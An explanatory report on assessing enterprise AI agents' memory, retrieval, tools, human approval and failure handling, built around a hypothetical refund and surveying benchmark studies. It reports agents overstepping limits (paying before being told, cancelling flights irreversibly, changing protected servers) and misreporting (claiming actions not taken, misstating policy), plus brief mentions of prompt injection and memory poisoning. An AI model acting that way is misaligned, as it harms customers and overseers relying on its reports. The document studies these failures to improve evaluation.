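# Assessing memory, retrieval, tool safety, human oversight and safe failure in enterprise AI agents

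## What an enterprise AI agent is and how its parts fail

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can read information, call other programs and continue until a task ends. An enterprise agent does this inside a company, where it answers customers, changes records, moves money or manages servers, under the company's rules and with access to its data. The most common measure of an agent is the share of tasks it completes. That share can be high even when the agent relies on outdated records, skips required approvals or pays people twice. Much of the research on assessing agents is about finding such failures.

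*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the software company SAP, compares testing a language model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under different driving conditions. It adds that research tests rarely cover companies' needs for data access that depends on an employee's role, behaviour reliable enough to audit, long-running interactions, and compliance with regulation.

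An agent runs in a loop. A program called the harness sends the model text containing standing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for another program to do something, such as look up an order or issue a refund. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message or the harness reaches a limit. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the harness and model together. A score may therefore no longer apply if a company replaces either one.

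### One refund, five ways to get it wrong

A hypothetical retailer's agent promised a customer a partial refund of 40 dollars for a damaged lamp. She sent photographs, and in a later conversation the agent raised the amount to 55 dollars. Last month the retailer changed its refund policy so that a supervisor must approve any refund above 50 dollars, down from 75. The payment service is sometimes slow and may time out after it has already paid. Today the customer writes to ask where her money is. The correct outcome is a single payment of 55 dollars against the right order, after a supervisor reviews the case and approves the refund.

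Memory is the information the system keeps between sessions, often as short notes in a database. Suppose the notes contain both amounts and a search returns the older one, so the agent pays 40 dollars. Nothing in the run looks odd, since the retailer did once promise that amount. Because 40 dollars is under the limit, the memory error also keeps the case from reaching a supervisor.

Retrieval means finding documents or records and adding them to the model's input. Here the retailer never removed the previous policy from its document store, and the agent's search returns that version. The agent pays 55 dollars without asking anyone, and it can cite the sentence that allowed the payment. Its answer is grounded, meaning the retrieved text supports it. But that text is stale, because it was correct only until the retailer replaced it.

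Tool calls can go wrong even when the agent has the right facts. The customer bought the same lamp in two separate orders, and the agent sends the refund tool the right amount with the wrong order number. The tool accepts the request because the order exists and belongs to her. She gets the right amount, but the order for the damaged lamp still shows no refund, so somebody may refund it again next week.

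Human oversight usually takes the form of an approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person to accept or reject an action. The gate can fail when, for example, a supervisor with forty requests in the queue accepts one without opening it. If the order number in that request was wrong, the error remains and the request is now recorded as approved by the supervisor.

An agent can also fail in how it responds to a fault. Suppose the payment service pays the 55 dollars, but its reply never arrives. The harness can't distinguish this from a failed payment, so the agent tries again and the customer receives 110 dollars. Programmers guard against this by making the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. For example, the service might record a number for each request and ignore any request whose number it has already handled. Without such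 protection, the agent should check the payment records before retrying, or escalate, meaning hand the unfinished case to a person.

### The answer, the end state and the trajectory

A tester can look for these failures in the agent's final answer, in the end state (the condition of the databases and other systems after the run) or in the trajectory (the full, ordered record of what the agent read, wrote and called). The answer and the end state can differ. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

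In the refund case, the agent could send a message announcing that 55 dollars is on its way after a correct run, a refund to the wrong order or a double payment. The payment records show which of these happened, but they don't show whether a supervisor approved the payment first unless the retailer stores approvals there too. To address this problem, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, check the records and mailboxes of every simulated business, then read the trajectory to find out whether the agent asked before it paid. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a related case in which an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number earns the same score as one that looked the number up.

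Agents that reach the correct end state still break rules fairly often, at least in simulated customer service. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service, and rechecked the runs it scored as successes. The six checks included whether the agent followed the policy, described it truthfully, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check. When those runs no longer counted as successes, the retail success rate fell from 79% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and from 68% to 16% for Mistral-Large-3. This reversed the ranking of the last two models, so a company choosing between them by success rate would have picked differently.

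A language model did most of that checking, but the researchers read all 131 flagged airline cases themselves and agreed with about 94% of the flags, so the effect isn't an artefact of the grader. The harder problem is that their filter ignores severity. It disqualifies a run for any violation, so a misstated rule about fees counts as much as a refund that the policy forbids. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) needs the same caution. It reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one very common violation, the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the test's rules forbid but few customers would notice. Other hidden failures are clearly serious. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected 21,730 agent runs on nine tests, and a search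 through part of the logs found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

Trajectory grading can also be too strict. Anthropic advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Yet its own sample test for a refund agent requires calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of at most 100 dollars and send a confirmation. This is consistent with the advice if the tester requires only the steps that are mandatory under the company's rules. A test of the retailer's agent would then require the supervisor's approval before the payment, but let the agent read the order and the policy in either sequence.

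None of these grades shows whether the supervisor read the request. Careless and careful approvals leave much the same entry in the log, so telling them apart requires studying the supervisors.

### Why an agent that does nothing can look safe

An agent that never issues a refund gets full marks on a test that counts only harmful actions, because it never pays the wrong amount or pays twice. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of the 40 agent safety tests they examined measured safety but not useful work.

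Tests of task completion tend to have the opposite fault. *Designing for Doubt* argues that under most current scoring, an agent that lacks a needed detail does at least as well by guessing as by asking, since asking uses up turns and risks leaving the task unfinished. Some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Task-completion tests can also reward doing nothing, though. The same paper cites a finding that an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o did.

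A better design pairs each task in which the agent should act with a near-identical one in which it should not. For the retailer, the supervisor's approval would be on file in one version and missing in the other. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 such pairs, each differing in a single detail of the request, the data or the tools, and gives credit only when an agent handles both halves correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and random choice can't exceed 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%. Each model attempted each task only once, so small gaps between models mean little.

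The study also found agents that object too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook on the next departure, some agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and told the user that the rebooking had failed. A grader who read only the final message might mistake this for sensible restraint. Liu and colleagues catch the failure because they also search the trajectory for the irreversible call, in this case the cancellation.

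Evaluations need to count requests for help separately, because otherwise an agent could pass by asking about everything. Olieslagers and colleagues give every trap a matched control in which the simulated user says yes and the agent ought to proceed, and they count the agent's questions on both. They work for Wajo, whose assistant they tested, so their design is more useful than their scores. *BARC-Bench* (2026) sorts runs into safe completion, deferral and unsafe action, so stopping to ask counts as neither a success nor a violation. However, its main safety figure is the share of tasks with no violation in any of five attempts. An agent that always deferred would score perfectly on this measure, so readers also need the share of deferrals.

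### The four-pillar study

*Beyond Task Completion*, by Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues (December 2025), is one attempt to test the parts separately. It shares only its main title with the paper by Cao and colleagues. The researchers, from IIIT Hyderabad and the cloud-management company MontyCloud, had tested an agent system in production and seen it finish tasks while breaking company policy in ways that existing checks missed. Their framework divides an assessment into four pillars: the model, memory, tools and the agent's environment.

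They tested it on three simulated jobs in CloudOps, the work of running a company's rented servers, storage and networks. In the cost job, an agent had to cut spending by 30% by shutting down underused servers, while following rules about which servers to prefer and whose approval to get. In the storage job, a folder of sensitive data had been open to the public for five days. The agent had to switch on logging before changing any access rules, then close the folder to the public without locking out authorised services. In the slowdown job, a payment service's response time had worsened by 60%, and several agents had to trace the problem to a network setting that somebody had changed five minutes earlier.

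For the model, the researchers measured whether the agent looked up the relevant policy and what else depended on the system in question before acting. For tools, they measured whether it used the required tools with the required parameters and whether it diagnosed the problem before intervening. For memory, they compared the agent's lookups with a list of the ones it needed, measuring precision (the share of retrieved items that were relevant) and recall (the share of needed items that it retrieved). For the environment, they measured task completion and violations of the protections on live systems. In their comparison, a conventional assessment would have reported only the top two rows below.

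| Measure (%) | Cost job | Storage job | Slowdown job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Required tools used | 80 | 97 | 62 |
| Diagnosis before action | 100 | 33 | 53 |
| Mandatory calls with required parameters | 100 | 67 | 62 |
| Policy looked up before acting | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| Dependencies looked up before acting | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| Memory precision | 33.7 | 30.0 | 75.6 |
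| Memory recall | 37.9 | 13.1 | 50.7 |

The storage job shows why the framework is useful. The agent scored close to perfect on completion and tool use, but it retrieved barely an eighth of the stored information it needed, took the steps in the right order only a third of the time, and never checked what else relied on the folder. In a real company, skipping that check can cause a security fix to take down a working service.

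The cost job scored zero for completion because the agent stopped to ask permission before shutting servers down. The scenario's own rules called for approval, so the zero may reflect correct behaviour. The researchers interpreted the 33% for policy lookups as a sign that the agent acted without consulting the guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with runs that ended with the agent asking permission.

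In the slowdown job, when the agent had to link two facts, such as a recent change and the layout of the network, everything it retrieved from memory was relevant, but it found only 26.5% of what it needed. This job also had the most tool failures, averaging 7.67 compared with 1.00 in the cost job. Most were diagnostic or verification steps that the agents skipped. These are raw counts, and a job with several agents and more required steps has more chances to fail. Agents changed protected live servers only in this job. A language model that graded the job gave it 100% for completion, compared with 33% based on the logs.

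These results come from nine runs, three per job, all with GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper appeared. A figure of 33% will often mean one run out of three. Another language model generated the data, and the researchers decided which steps counted as correct, which they acknowledge may exclude other valid solutions. A run cost about six cents on average, so expense can't explain why there were so few. No human reviewer took part, and the environment checks did not measure recovery from faults, so the experiment left out two of the places where the refund can fail. The percentages are no guide to how often enterprise agents fail, but the nine runs do show that completion scores can differ from scores on the other measures, sometimes in the same job.

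### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers all five parts. Anthropic notes that automated tests are repeatable and put no users at risk, but create false confidence when they don't resemble real use. Monitoring a live system captures real behaviour, but there is often no known right answer to grade it against, and a fault has usually reached a customer before anyone notices. The kinds of evidence available for the retailer divide roughly as follows.

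| Evidence | Question about the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | Does it recall 55 dollars rather than 40, and find the current policy? |
| Simulated workplaces | Does it refund the right order, within the rules, every time? |
| Hostile inputs | Can text hidden in an email or document redirect the money? |
| Deliberately broken tools | Does it pay twice when the payment service times out? |
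| Studies of human reviewers | Do supervisors notice a wrong order number? |
| Records of agents in use | How often do real cases reach a supervisor, and how often does the supervisor refuse? |
| Incident reports | Which failures have already cost somebody money or data, and how did they unfold? |
| Audits of the tests themselves | Would a careful person reading the same runs give the same score? |

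## Testing memory with planted facts

A planted fact is one that testers put into an agent's history to check later whether the agent uses it. The test for the damaged lamp would begin with a simulated customer agreeing a 40-dollar refund with the agent and asking it not to pay yet. After several sessions about other matters, such as a late parcel or a change of address, she sends photographs in a new session, and the agent raises the amount to 55 dollars. She then opens another conversation and asks for her money without naming a sum, and the tester checks the payment records for a single payment of 55 dollars.

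Without the unrelated sessions, the model could read the amount earlier in the same conversation. The change is needed because an agent that keeps every old note would otherwise do as well as one that keeps its notes current. The final request must leave out the amount, or the agent won't need its memory. Because the tester wrote the whole history and knows the right answer in advance, a program can usually do the grading.

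### What LoCoMo and LongMemEval leave out

Two tests from 2024 served as models for later ones. Maharana and colleagues built LoCoMo from ten long dialogues, each spread over many sessions, with 1,986 questions about them. The dialogues don't contain answers to 446 of the questions, which the system should decline to answer. Wu and colleagues built LongMemEval, which has 500 questions. In the smaller of its two versions, the evidence for each question lies within a chat history of about 50 sessions, or roughly 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Some LongMemEval questions are about the order of events, and others are about facts that have changed.

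Most of these questions need little more than finding the right passage. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's draw on at most two earlier sessions. They found no updated facts in LoCoMo, and LongMemEval's updates span no more than two sessions.

Both tests also use questions that indicate what to look for, such as a question about the user's budget. An agent at work may instead get a request such as "please send the money", and has to recognise that somebody agreed an amount earlier. It then has to put that amount into a tool call, which neither test requires.

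### Finding the stage that failed

A payment of 40 dollars doesn't reveal what went wrong. At least five different faults could produce it, and they call for different repairs.

| Failure | What happened to the refund |
|---|---|
| Not stored | The agent never saved the change to 55 dollars |
| Stored wrongly | It saved 55 dollars against the wrong order |
| Not retrieved | The note is correct, but the search didn't return it |
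| Retrieved but stale | The search returned only the old 40-dollar note |
| Retrieved but ignored | The model received the 55-dollar note and paid 40 dollars anyway |

To tell these apart, a tester needs to see the memory store, the exact text the model received and the answer. *EvalMem* (2026), by researchers at Nankai University, two other universities and the phone maker vivo, describes a way to automate the comparison. The method uses three examiners, each a language model with a narrow task.

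The encoding examiner searches the memory store for the fact and records whether it is present, missing, ambiguous or wrong. The retrieval examiner checks the records that the system's own search passed to the model. If the fact is in the store but absent from those records, it reports a retrieval fault. If the fact is missing from the store too, only a storage fault is reported, because search cannot find a fact that was never saved. The retrieval examiner also reports a fault when the fact ranks below fifth place or makes up less than a fifth of the retrieved text. The generation examiner replaces the retrieved text with clean, complete evidence and checks whether the model can now answer. Only wrong answers receive fault codes, and each can receive several.

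If the examiner overlooks a fact that is in the store, it misclassifies a retrieval fault as a storage fault. It missed 29.8% of the facts known to be present when it searched with the question alone, but 4.4% when it searched repeatedly, using both the question and the original evidence.

The researchers ran seven memory systems with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. On LoCoMo, they traced retrieval faults in 22.1% of all questions, storage faults in 7.7% and generation faults in 6.5%. The order was the same on LongMemEval and on their own test, in which the user's circumstances keep changing. A stored fact failed to reach the model in only 12.0% of LoCoMo questions. In most of the other retrieval faults, the fact reached the model but was too far down the list or surrounded by too much text. Fetching 20 records instead of 10 reduced the number of facts the search missed, but faults from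 irrelevant text more than doubled and accuracy fell.

The method can also miss the failure in the last row of the table. If the search returns both refund notes and the model picks 40 dollars, the retrieval examiner still finds the 55-dollar note where it should be. The generation examiner then gives the model clean evidence, and the model gets the amount right. The wrong payment therefore gets no code unless the note was badly placed. This makes the low rate of generation faults in *EvalMem* weak evidence of how often models mishandle conflicting notes.

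*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring that loss. Its 400 tasks require an agent to fill in a tool call with details that the user gave only in earlier sessions. To make sure that each task needed memory, the researchers kept it only if another model failed it without the history. They scored the details by F1, which combines precision and recall. Agents scored 10.0 with no retrieval, 30.7 with the best ordinary search and 53.8 when given the right memories.

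Better search could improve scores a lot, but even with perfect search, agents missed almost half of the possible score. Missed retrieval was the most common error throughout, though with stronger memory systems, a larger share of errors came from agents retrieving a fact and not using it. Agents also made up values that the user had never given when they should have kept the tool's default. The experiments used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, so the remaining gap may be a different size for current models.

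### Penalising outdated answers

Most recall scores don't account for answers that contain everything they should but also repeat something the user has withdrawn. Uddin and colleagues designed a test called Memora to catch this error. They simulated conversations between an assistant and ten fictional professionals over a week, a month and a quarter. The quarterly histories average 1,991 sessions and 1,171 memory changes per person, and more than a third of those changes are updates or deletions. The 600 questions require the assistant to recall information, reason over it (for example, to work out how much of the grocery budget is left) or recommend something that fits the user's current tastes.

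Each question has two lists of criteria. One names the valid items that an answer must contain, and the other names the outdated items that it must leave out. Three language models judge each criterion and the majority decides; people who checked these judgements agreed with 88.3% of them. The score, forgetting-aware memory accuracy, is

FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of valid items that the answer contains. FAA is the share of outdated items that it leaves out, so 1 − FAA is the share that it repeats. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of items on the two lists. If there are *P* valid items and *F* outdated ones, and the answer repeats *s* of the outdated ones, the penalty is F/(P + F) × s/F = s/(P + F). Each repeated item therefore adds 1/(P + F) to the penalty. The maximum with zero only stops the score from going negative.

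For example, a question might have three valid items and one outdated item, with λ equal to 1/4. An answer that includes all three valid items and the outdated one has an MPA of 1 and an FAA of 0. Its score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, whereas its plain recall score would be 1.

An answer that leaves out one of the three valid items but repeats nothing outdated scores lower, at 2/3, or about 0.67. An omission always lowers the FAMA score more than a repeated outdated item does, because the omission lowers it by 1/P and the outdated item by 1/(P + F). That weighting is reasonable for film recommendations, but a retailer whose agent quotes a withdrawn refund amount would probably want outdated items to be penalized more, and should set its own penalty.

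The penalty still changes how some systems rank. In the monthly histories, the memory system LangMem came first with or without the penalty, but the systems below it changed order. On valid items alone, MemoryOS and A-Mem scored 112.8 and 112.0 out of 300, ahead of Nemori at 105.4. With outdated items counted, Nemori led at 90.0, ahead of MemoryOS at 84.4 and A-Mem at 82.5. The average penalty for memory systems also grew with the length of the history, from 18.2 points for a week to 29.5 for a quarter, as more withdrawn facts accumulated in the store.

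Language models without a memory system showed the opposite trend, but only because long histories no longer fit into their input, so outdated facts dropped out along with valid ones. On recall questions, the memory systems did much better than the plain models, even though they ran on GPT-4o-mini and the plain models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the memory systems and plain models did poorly at reasoning over many sessions. The best score was 30 out of 100, on the weekly histories, and many were below 10.

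Uddin and colleagues read 75 errors made by the best memory system for each task. Outdated preferences explained 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. Incomplete retrieval explained 18 of the 25 recall errors and all 25 reasoning errors. For example, an agent that had retrieved only some of a month's expenses could say vaguely that the user was within budget but couldn't work out how much of the budget remained.

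### Changes that nobody announces

Unlike the users in Memora, real customers often don't say when something has changed. For example, the lamp's owner might mention in passing that a courier has collected it and that the replacement looks lovely. She hasn't mentioned the refund, but the agent should no longer assume she is owed one.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 everyday scenarios of this sort, each placed within up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In half, the new remark concerns the same fact as the old one. For example, a user who lived in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, the new remark concerns a different fact that affects the old one. For example, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, and the assistant should infer that they can't cycle for now.

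Each scenario has three probes, for a total of 1,200 queries. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is a request that presupposes the old fact, such as one for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day, and the assistant should object. The third is a request for a plan for this week's commute, with no mention of the bicycle or the leg. The table shows results averaged over the two kinds of change.

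| Percent correct | Recognises the change | Rejects the false premise | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

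The middle column is the most worrying for customer service, because customers often build assumptions into their requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four in five changes when asked directly, but accepted the outdated assumption in most of the scenarios where the user took it for granted. The models date from early 2026 at the latest, so the 55.2% may not hold for newer ones. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is also surprisingly wide for two flagship models released within weeks of each other, and settings may explain part of it.

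On direct questions, LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems in the study, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases but still answered wrongly in 56.1% of those. On questions with false premises, 99.0% of answers were wrong despite the new evidence. Chao and colleagues traced these errors to the storage step. When a new remark arrived, LightMem had the conflicting old note among its top three matches 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those old notes as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store, and the model had to choose between them later.

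The researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, makes the choice when the new remark arrives. A language model reviews the old notes that the remark might affect, including notes on related subjects, and keeps, replaces or retires each one. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the researchers tested CUPMem on their own scenarios, so the size of the gain needs confirming elsewhere. CUPMem did worse when the agent had to act on the change without a cue, reaching only 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system.

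### Acting on the latest value

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) describes MERIT, a test that grades what an agent does, whereas STALE grades what an assistant writes. In MERIT, a customer-support agent must refund an amount agreed earlier, an IT agent must apply a configuration fix found in a previous incident, and a personal assistant must book according to standing preferences. Related sessions come in groups of four to six. Some plant a fact, some may revise it, some need it, and others can be completed without it. In the hardest version, the fact changes along the way and only the latest value counts.

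A leak check makes the results easier to trust. The program that generates the tasks confirms that the needed value appears neither in the final request nor in the databases that the agent can read. In the pilot, agents with no memory scored zero on the memory tasks in all nine combinations of job and difficulty, but completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't need memory. The tasks were therefore feasible, and the missing values were available only through memory.

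The second safeguard is to give credit only if the required condition is false when a session starts and becomes true during it. Mishra and Mishra added this rule because some agents in early runs paid the refund in the session that planted it, although the user had told them to wait. The later session was then wrongly counted as a success because the refund was already in the database. In the pilot, the condition was already met at the start of the session in 22 tasks, and all 22 count as failures.

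The tests compared several kinds of memory. Full replay puts every earlier transcript into the model's input. Embedding retrieval turns past text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then returns the passages closest in meaning to the current request. A rolling summary is a short account that a language model rewrites after every session. A fact store keeps one entry per fact and overwrites it when the fact changes. A hybrid combines the fact store with retrieval.

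The study covers 23,440 scored sessions and cost $42.57. A pilot of 9,940 sessions used GPT-4.1 mini. The main experiment added 13,500 sessions with GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-4.1 mini ran the memory for all three. These are the results for facts that had changed.

| Tasks completed (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: customer support | 90 | 70 | 70 |
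| Retrieval: IT operations | 95 | 45 | 38 |
| Retrieval: personal assistant | 30 | 60 | 37 |
| Summary: customer support | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Summary: IT operations | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Summary: personal assistant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fact store: customer support | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Fact store: IT operations | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Fact store: personal assistant | 70 | 90 | 90 |

Full replay scored 100% for every model. Retrieval did worse because "we agreed 40 dollars" and "we agreed 55 dollars" are about equally close in meaning to a request for the refund, so it returns both, with nothing to show which is newer. Full replay keeps the two statements in order, and the summary and the fact store normally remove the old amount before the agent needs it. Adding retrieval to the fact store brought the old values back, and in the pilot the hybrid did worse on changed facts than the fact store alone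 in all three jobs.

A test without changed facts would have misled a buyer. In the pilot's IT tasks, when a single fact stayed the same, retrieval succeeded every time and the fact store succeeded only 55% of the time. When the fact changed, retrieval fell to 35% and the fact store rose to 75%. A single run can also mislead. On the same type of customer-support task, GPT-4.1 mini with retrieval scored 45%, 90% and 75% with three different random seeds.

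In the study's pilot, agents acted on a correctly retrieved value in only 30 of 55 cases (55%), all with GPT-4.1 mini, embedding retrieval and changed facts. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 67%. The measurement also tends to undercount use, because a program looks for the exact value in the tool call and can miss one that the agent has reformatted. One person checked 100 sessions and disagreed with the program on seven, all for this reason. Some of the agents that didn't use the value had asked the user which amount was right, which the retailer might well prefer to a guess. The result is good evidence that agents don't always use the facts they retrieve, but it doesn't establish how often agents in general ignore their memory.

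How a company builds each kind of memory can matter as much as which kind it picks. Mishra and Mishra first tried a summary that cut off old text, and the agent completed between 0% and 15% of the tasks with changed facts. With a summary written by a language model, it completed 70% to 100%. When they replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts with a language model, success on IT tasks that combined several facts dropped from 100% to 40%, because the model missed technical details that the rules had caught, so those facts were never stored. When they mixed deliberately outdated records into the history at a rate of 30%, the hybrid lost 25 points in customer support, the only loss that remained significant after statistical correction. Records planted by an attacker are a separate problem, known as memory poisoning.

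The designs differ little in cost at this scale. In simple customer-support tasks, a session cost about 0.07 cents with the fact store and 0.13 cents with full replay. Replay gave the least improvement for its cost, which rises with every session a customer adds.

Mishra and Mishra also ran one set of customer-support tasks on newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75% with retrieval and 100% with replay, summary or fact store, so the weakness of retrieval isn't confined to old models. Even with full replay, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75%, because it sometimes quoted the right amount and then declined to pay. In those cases it pointed out that only the customer's own claims supported the higher amount, and asked for a supervisor's confirmation. MERIT counts this as failure, but the retailer's policy requires this step for a 55-dollar refund. Forgetting doesn't explain these refusals,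 because the model had the whole history in front of it.

The tasks are synthetic, with scripted users and ten groups of sessions for each combination of job, difficulty and memory design. Only GPT-4.1 mini went through the main experiment with three seeds, and each kind of memory has one serious implementation. The large gaps between retrieval and the designs that overwrite old values should hold despite these limits, but gaps of five or ten points may not.

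### Recall scores and linked work

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* that a memory system's recall score doesn't predict how well an agent works. If they are right, recall is a poor basis for choosing a memory system, though companies often use it. Their test, MemoryArena, has 701 tasks in which later sessions depend on earlier ones. An agent might buy six products that must be compatible with one another, plan a trip as more travellers join, narrow a web search as conditions are added, or work through a proof whose steps build on earlier results.

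The best agents completed only 12% of the shopping tasks and 28% of the searches, and none completed a group trip. He and colleagues contrast these results with LoCoMo recall scores, which they call nearly saturated. But their main results don't report the same agents' LoCoMo scores alongside their success rates, so readers can't tell whether agents with better recall also completed more tasks. The saturation claim is also doubtful, at least for the seven systems in *EvalMem*, whose highest LoCoMo accuracy was 75.3% with GPT-4o-mini and 78.1% with GPT-4.1.

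Low success could also have causes other than memory. Agents given their entire history, with no memory system that could lose information, also failed every group trip. Each traveller's plan has 30 slots with constraints tied to other people's choices, which is a hard planning problem even with perfect recall. The search tasks are more informative about memory. They produce very long records, and GPT-5-mini completed 6% of them with its full history and 28% with a simple keyword search over that history. MemoryArena does show that a high recall score can't replace a test of the work itself. It remains unknown whether recall predicts any of the differences between agents. Finding out would require running the same agents on both kinds of test and comparing their rankings.

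Even an agent that remembers everything can have outdated information, because facts change between sessions. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 161 multi-session service tasks, such as reservations and orders. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, completed 78% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48% in all three. The most common fault was a missing tool call, usually one that would have looked up information such as the customer's current membership benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that agents treat the history as if it were current.

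An agent can leave the database in the right state and still fail for skipping a lookup. This strictness is justified for refunds. The agent may correctly remember that the retailer owed 55 dollars, but only the payment records will show that a colleague in the shop paid it yesterday.

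## Testing retrieval with questions whose answers are known

Looking up a record helps only if the search returns the right one, and an agent in a large company may have to search hundreds of thousands of records. Testers check whether the search finds the right record by asking questions whose answers they already know. This is similar to planting a fact in the agent's history, except that the answer is in the company's documents. Retrieving documents and having a model answer from them is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

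### Building the test set

Each test item needs a question, the expected answer, the documents the answer depends on, and a date. The date matters because the right answer can change when a policy changes. Three items for the retailer might look like this.

| Question | Required evidence | Valid date | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a 55-dollar refund need a supervisor's approval? | Current refund policy | Today | Yes, the limit is 50 dollars |
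| Does a 55-dollar refund need a supervisor's approval? | Previous refund policy | Two months ago | No, the limit is 75 dollars |
| What is the refund limit for orders placed through a reseller? | None exists | Today | Not found |

Companies rarely publish their internal files, so Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), most of them at the AI software company Onyx, used language models to write the records of a fictional technology company. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* contains 500 questions and about 512,000 chat threads, emails, tickets, meeting transcripts and wiki pages. The researchers misfiled 8% of the documents and added near-copies of others with some facts changed. Some questions avoid the wording of the document that answers them. Others require finding every document in a group, or working out which of two conflicting documents replaced the other.

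A question written from one document may have a better answer in another. To catch such cases, Sun and colleagues ran three search systems and pooled the results. Three language-model judges then voted on whether each document was essential, useful or irrelevant. The researchers discarded any question whose list of required documents turned out to be wrong, and still treat the remaining lists as open to correction.

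Recall fell steadily as the researchers enlarged the collection from 5,000 documents to the full set, so a company that tests on a small sample of its files will get an inflated score. Wiki pages and support tickets each made up only about 1% of the documents, but they supplied evidence for 24% and 21% of the questions with listed evidence. *W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single ranking across all repositories can crowd out small but necessary ones, which is a good reason to report results by source.

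### Scoring a ranked list

Recall at *k* is the share of the required documents that appear among the first *k* results. Precision at *k* is the share of those *k* results that are relevant. Neither measure depends on the order of these results, but normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) does, and it also allows some documents to count for more than others.

DCG@k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over positions i = 1 to k

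nDCG@k = DCG@k / IDCG@k

Here relᵢ is the relevance grade of the document in position *i*, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible ordering. The logarithm reduces the credit for documents further down the list. Some versions replace relᵢ with 2^relᵢ − 1, so scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same formula.

Suppose the agent searches for the rule on a 55-dollar refund. Three documents are relevant: the current policy (grade 2), the notice announcing the change (grade 1) and the supervisors' approval instructions (grade 1). The search returns five results and misses the instructions.

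| Position | Document | Grade | Contribution to DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous refund policy | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Current refund policy | 2 | 2 / log₂ 3 = 1.26 |
| 3 | Lamp care guide | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Notice of the policy change | 1 | 1 / log₂ 5 = 0.43 |
| 5 | Delivery questions | 0 | 0 |

Recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40. The DCG is 1.69. The best ordering would put the three relevant documents first, giving an IDCG of 2 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 3.13, so nDCG at 5 is 1.69/3.13 = 0.54. Swapping the first two results would raise nDCG to 0.78 and leave recall and precision unchanged.

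All of this depends on giving the previous policy a grade of 0. A grader who looked only at the topic might give it a 2, because it also covers refund approvals. The same list would then score 0.88, even though the first result would lead the agent to skip the supervisor. The relevance grades, like the expected answer, therefore have to reflect the valid date.

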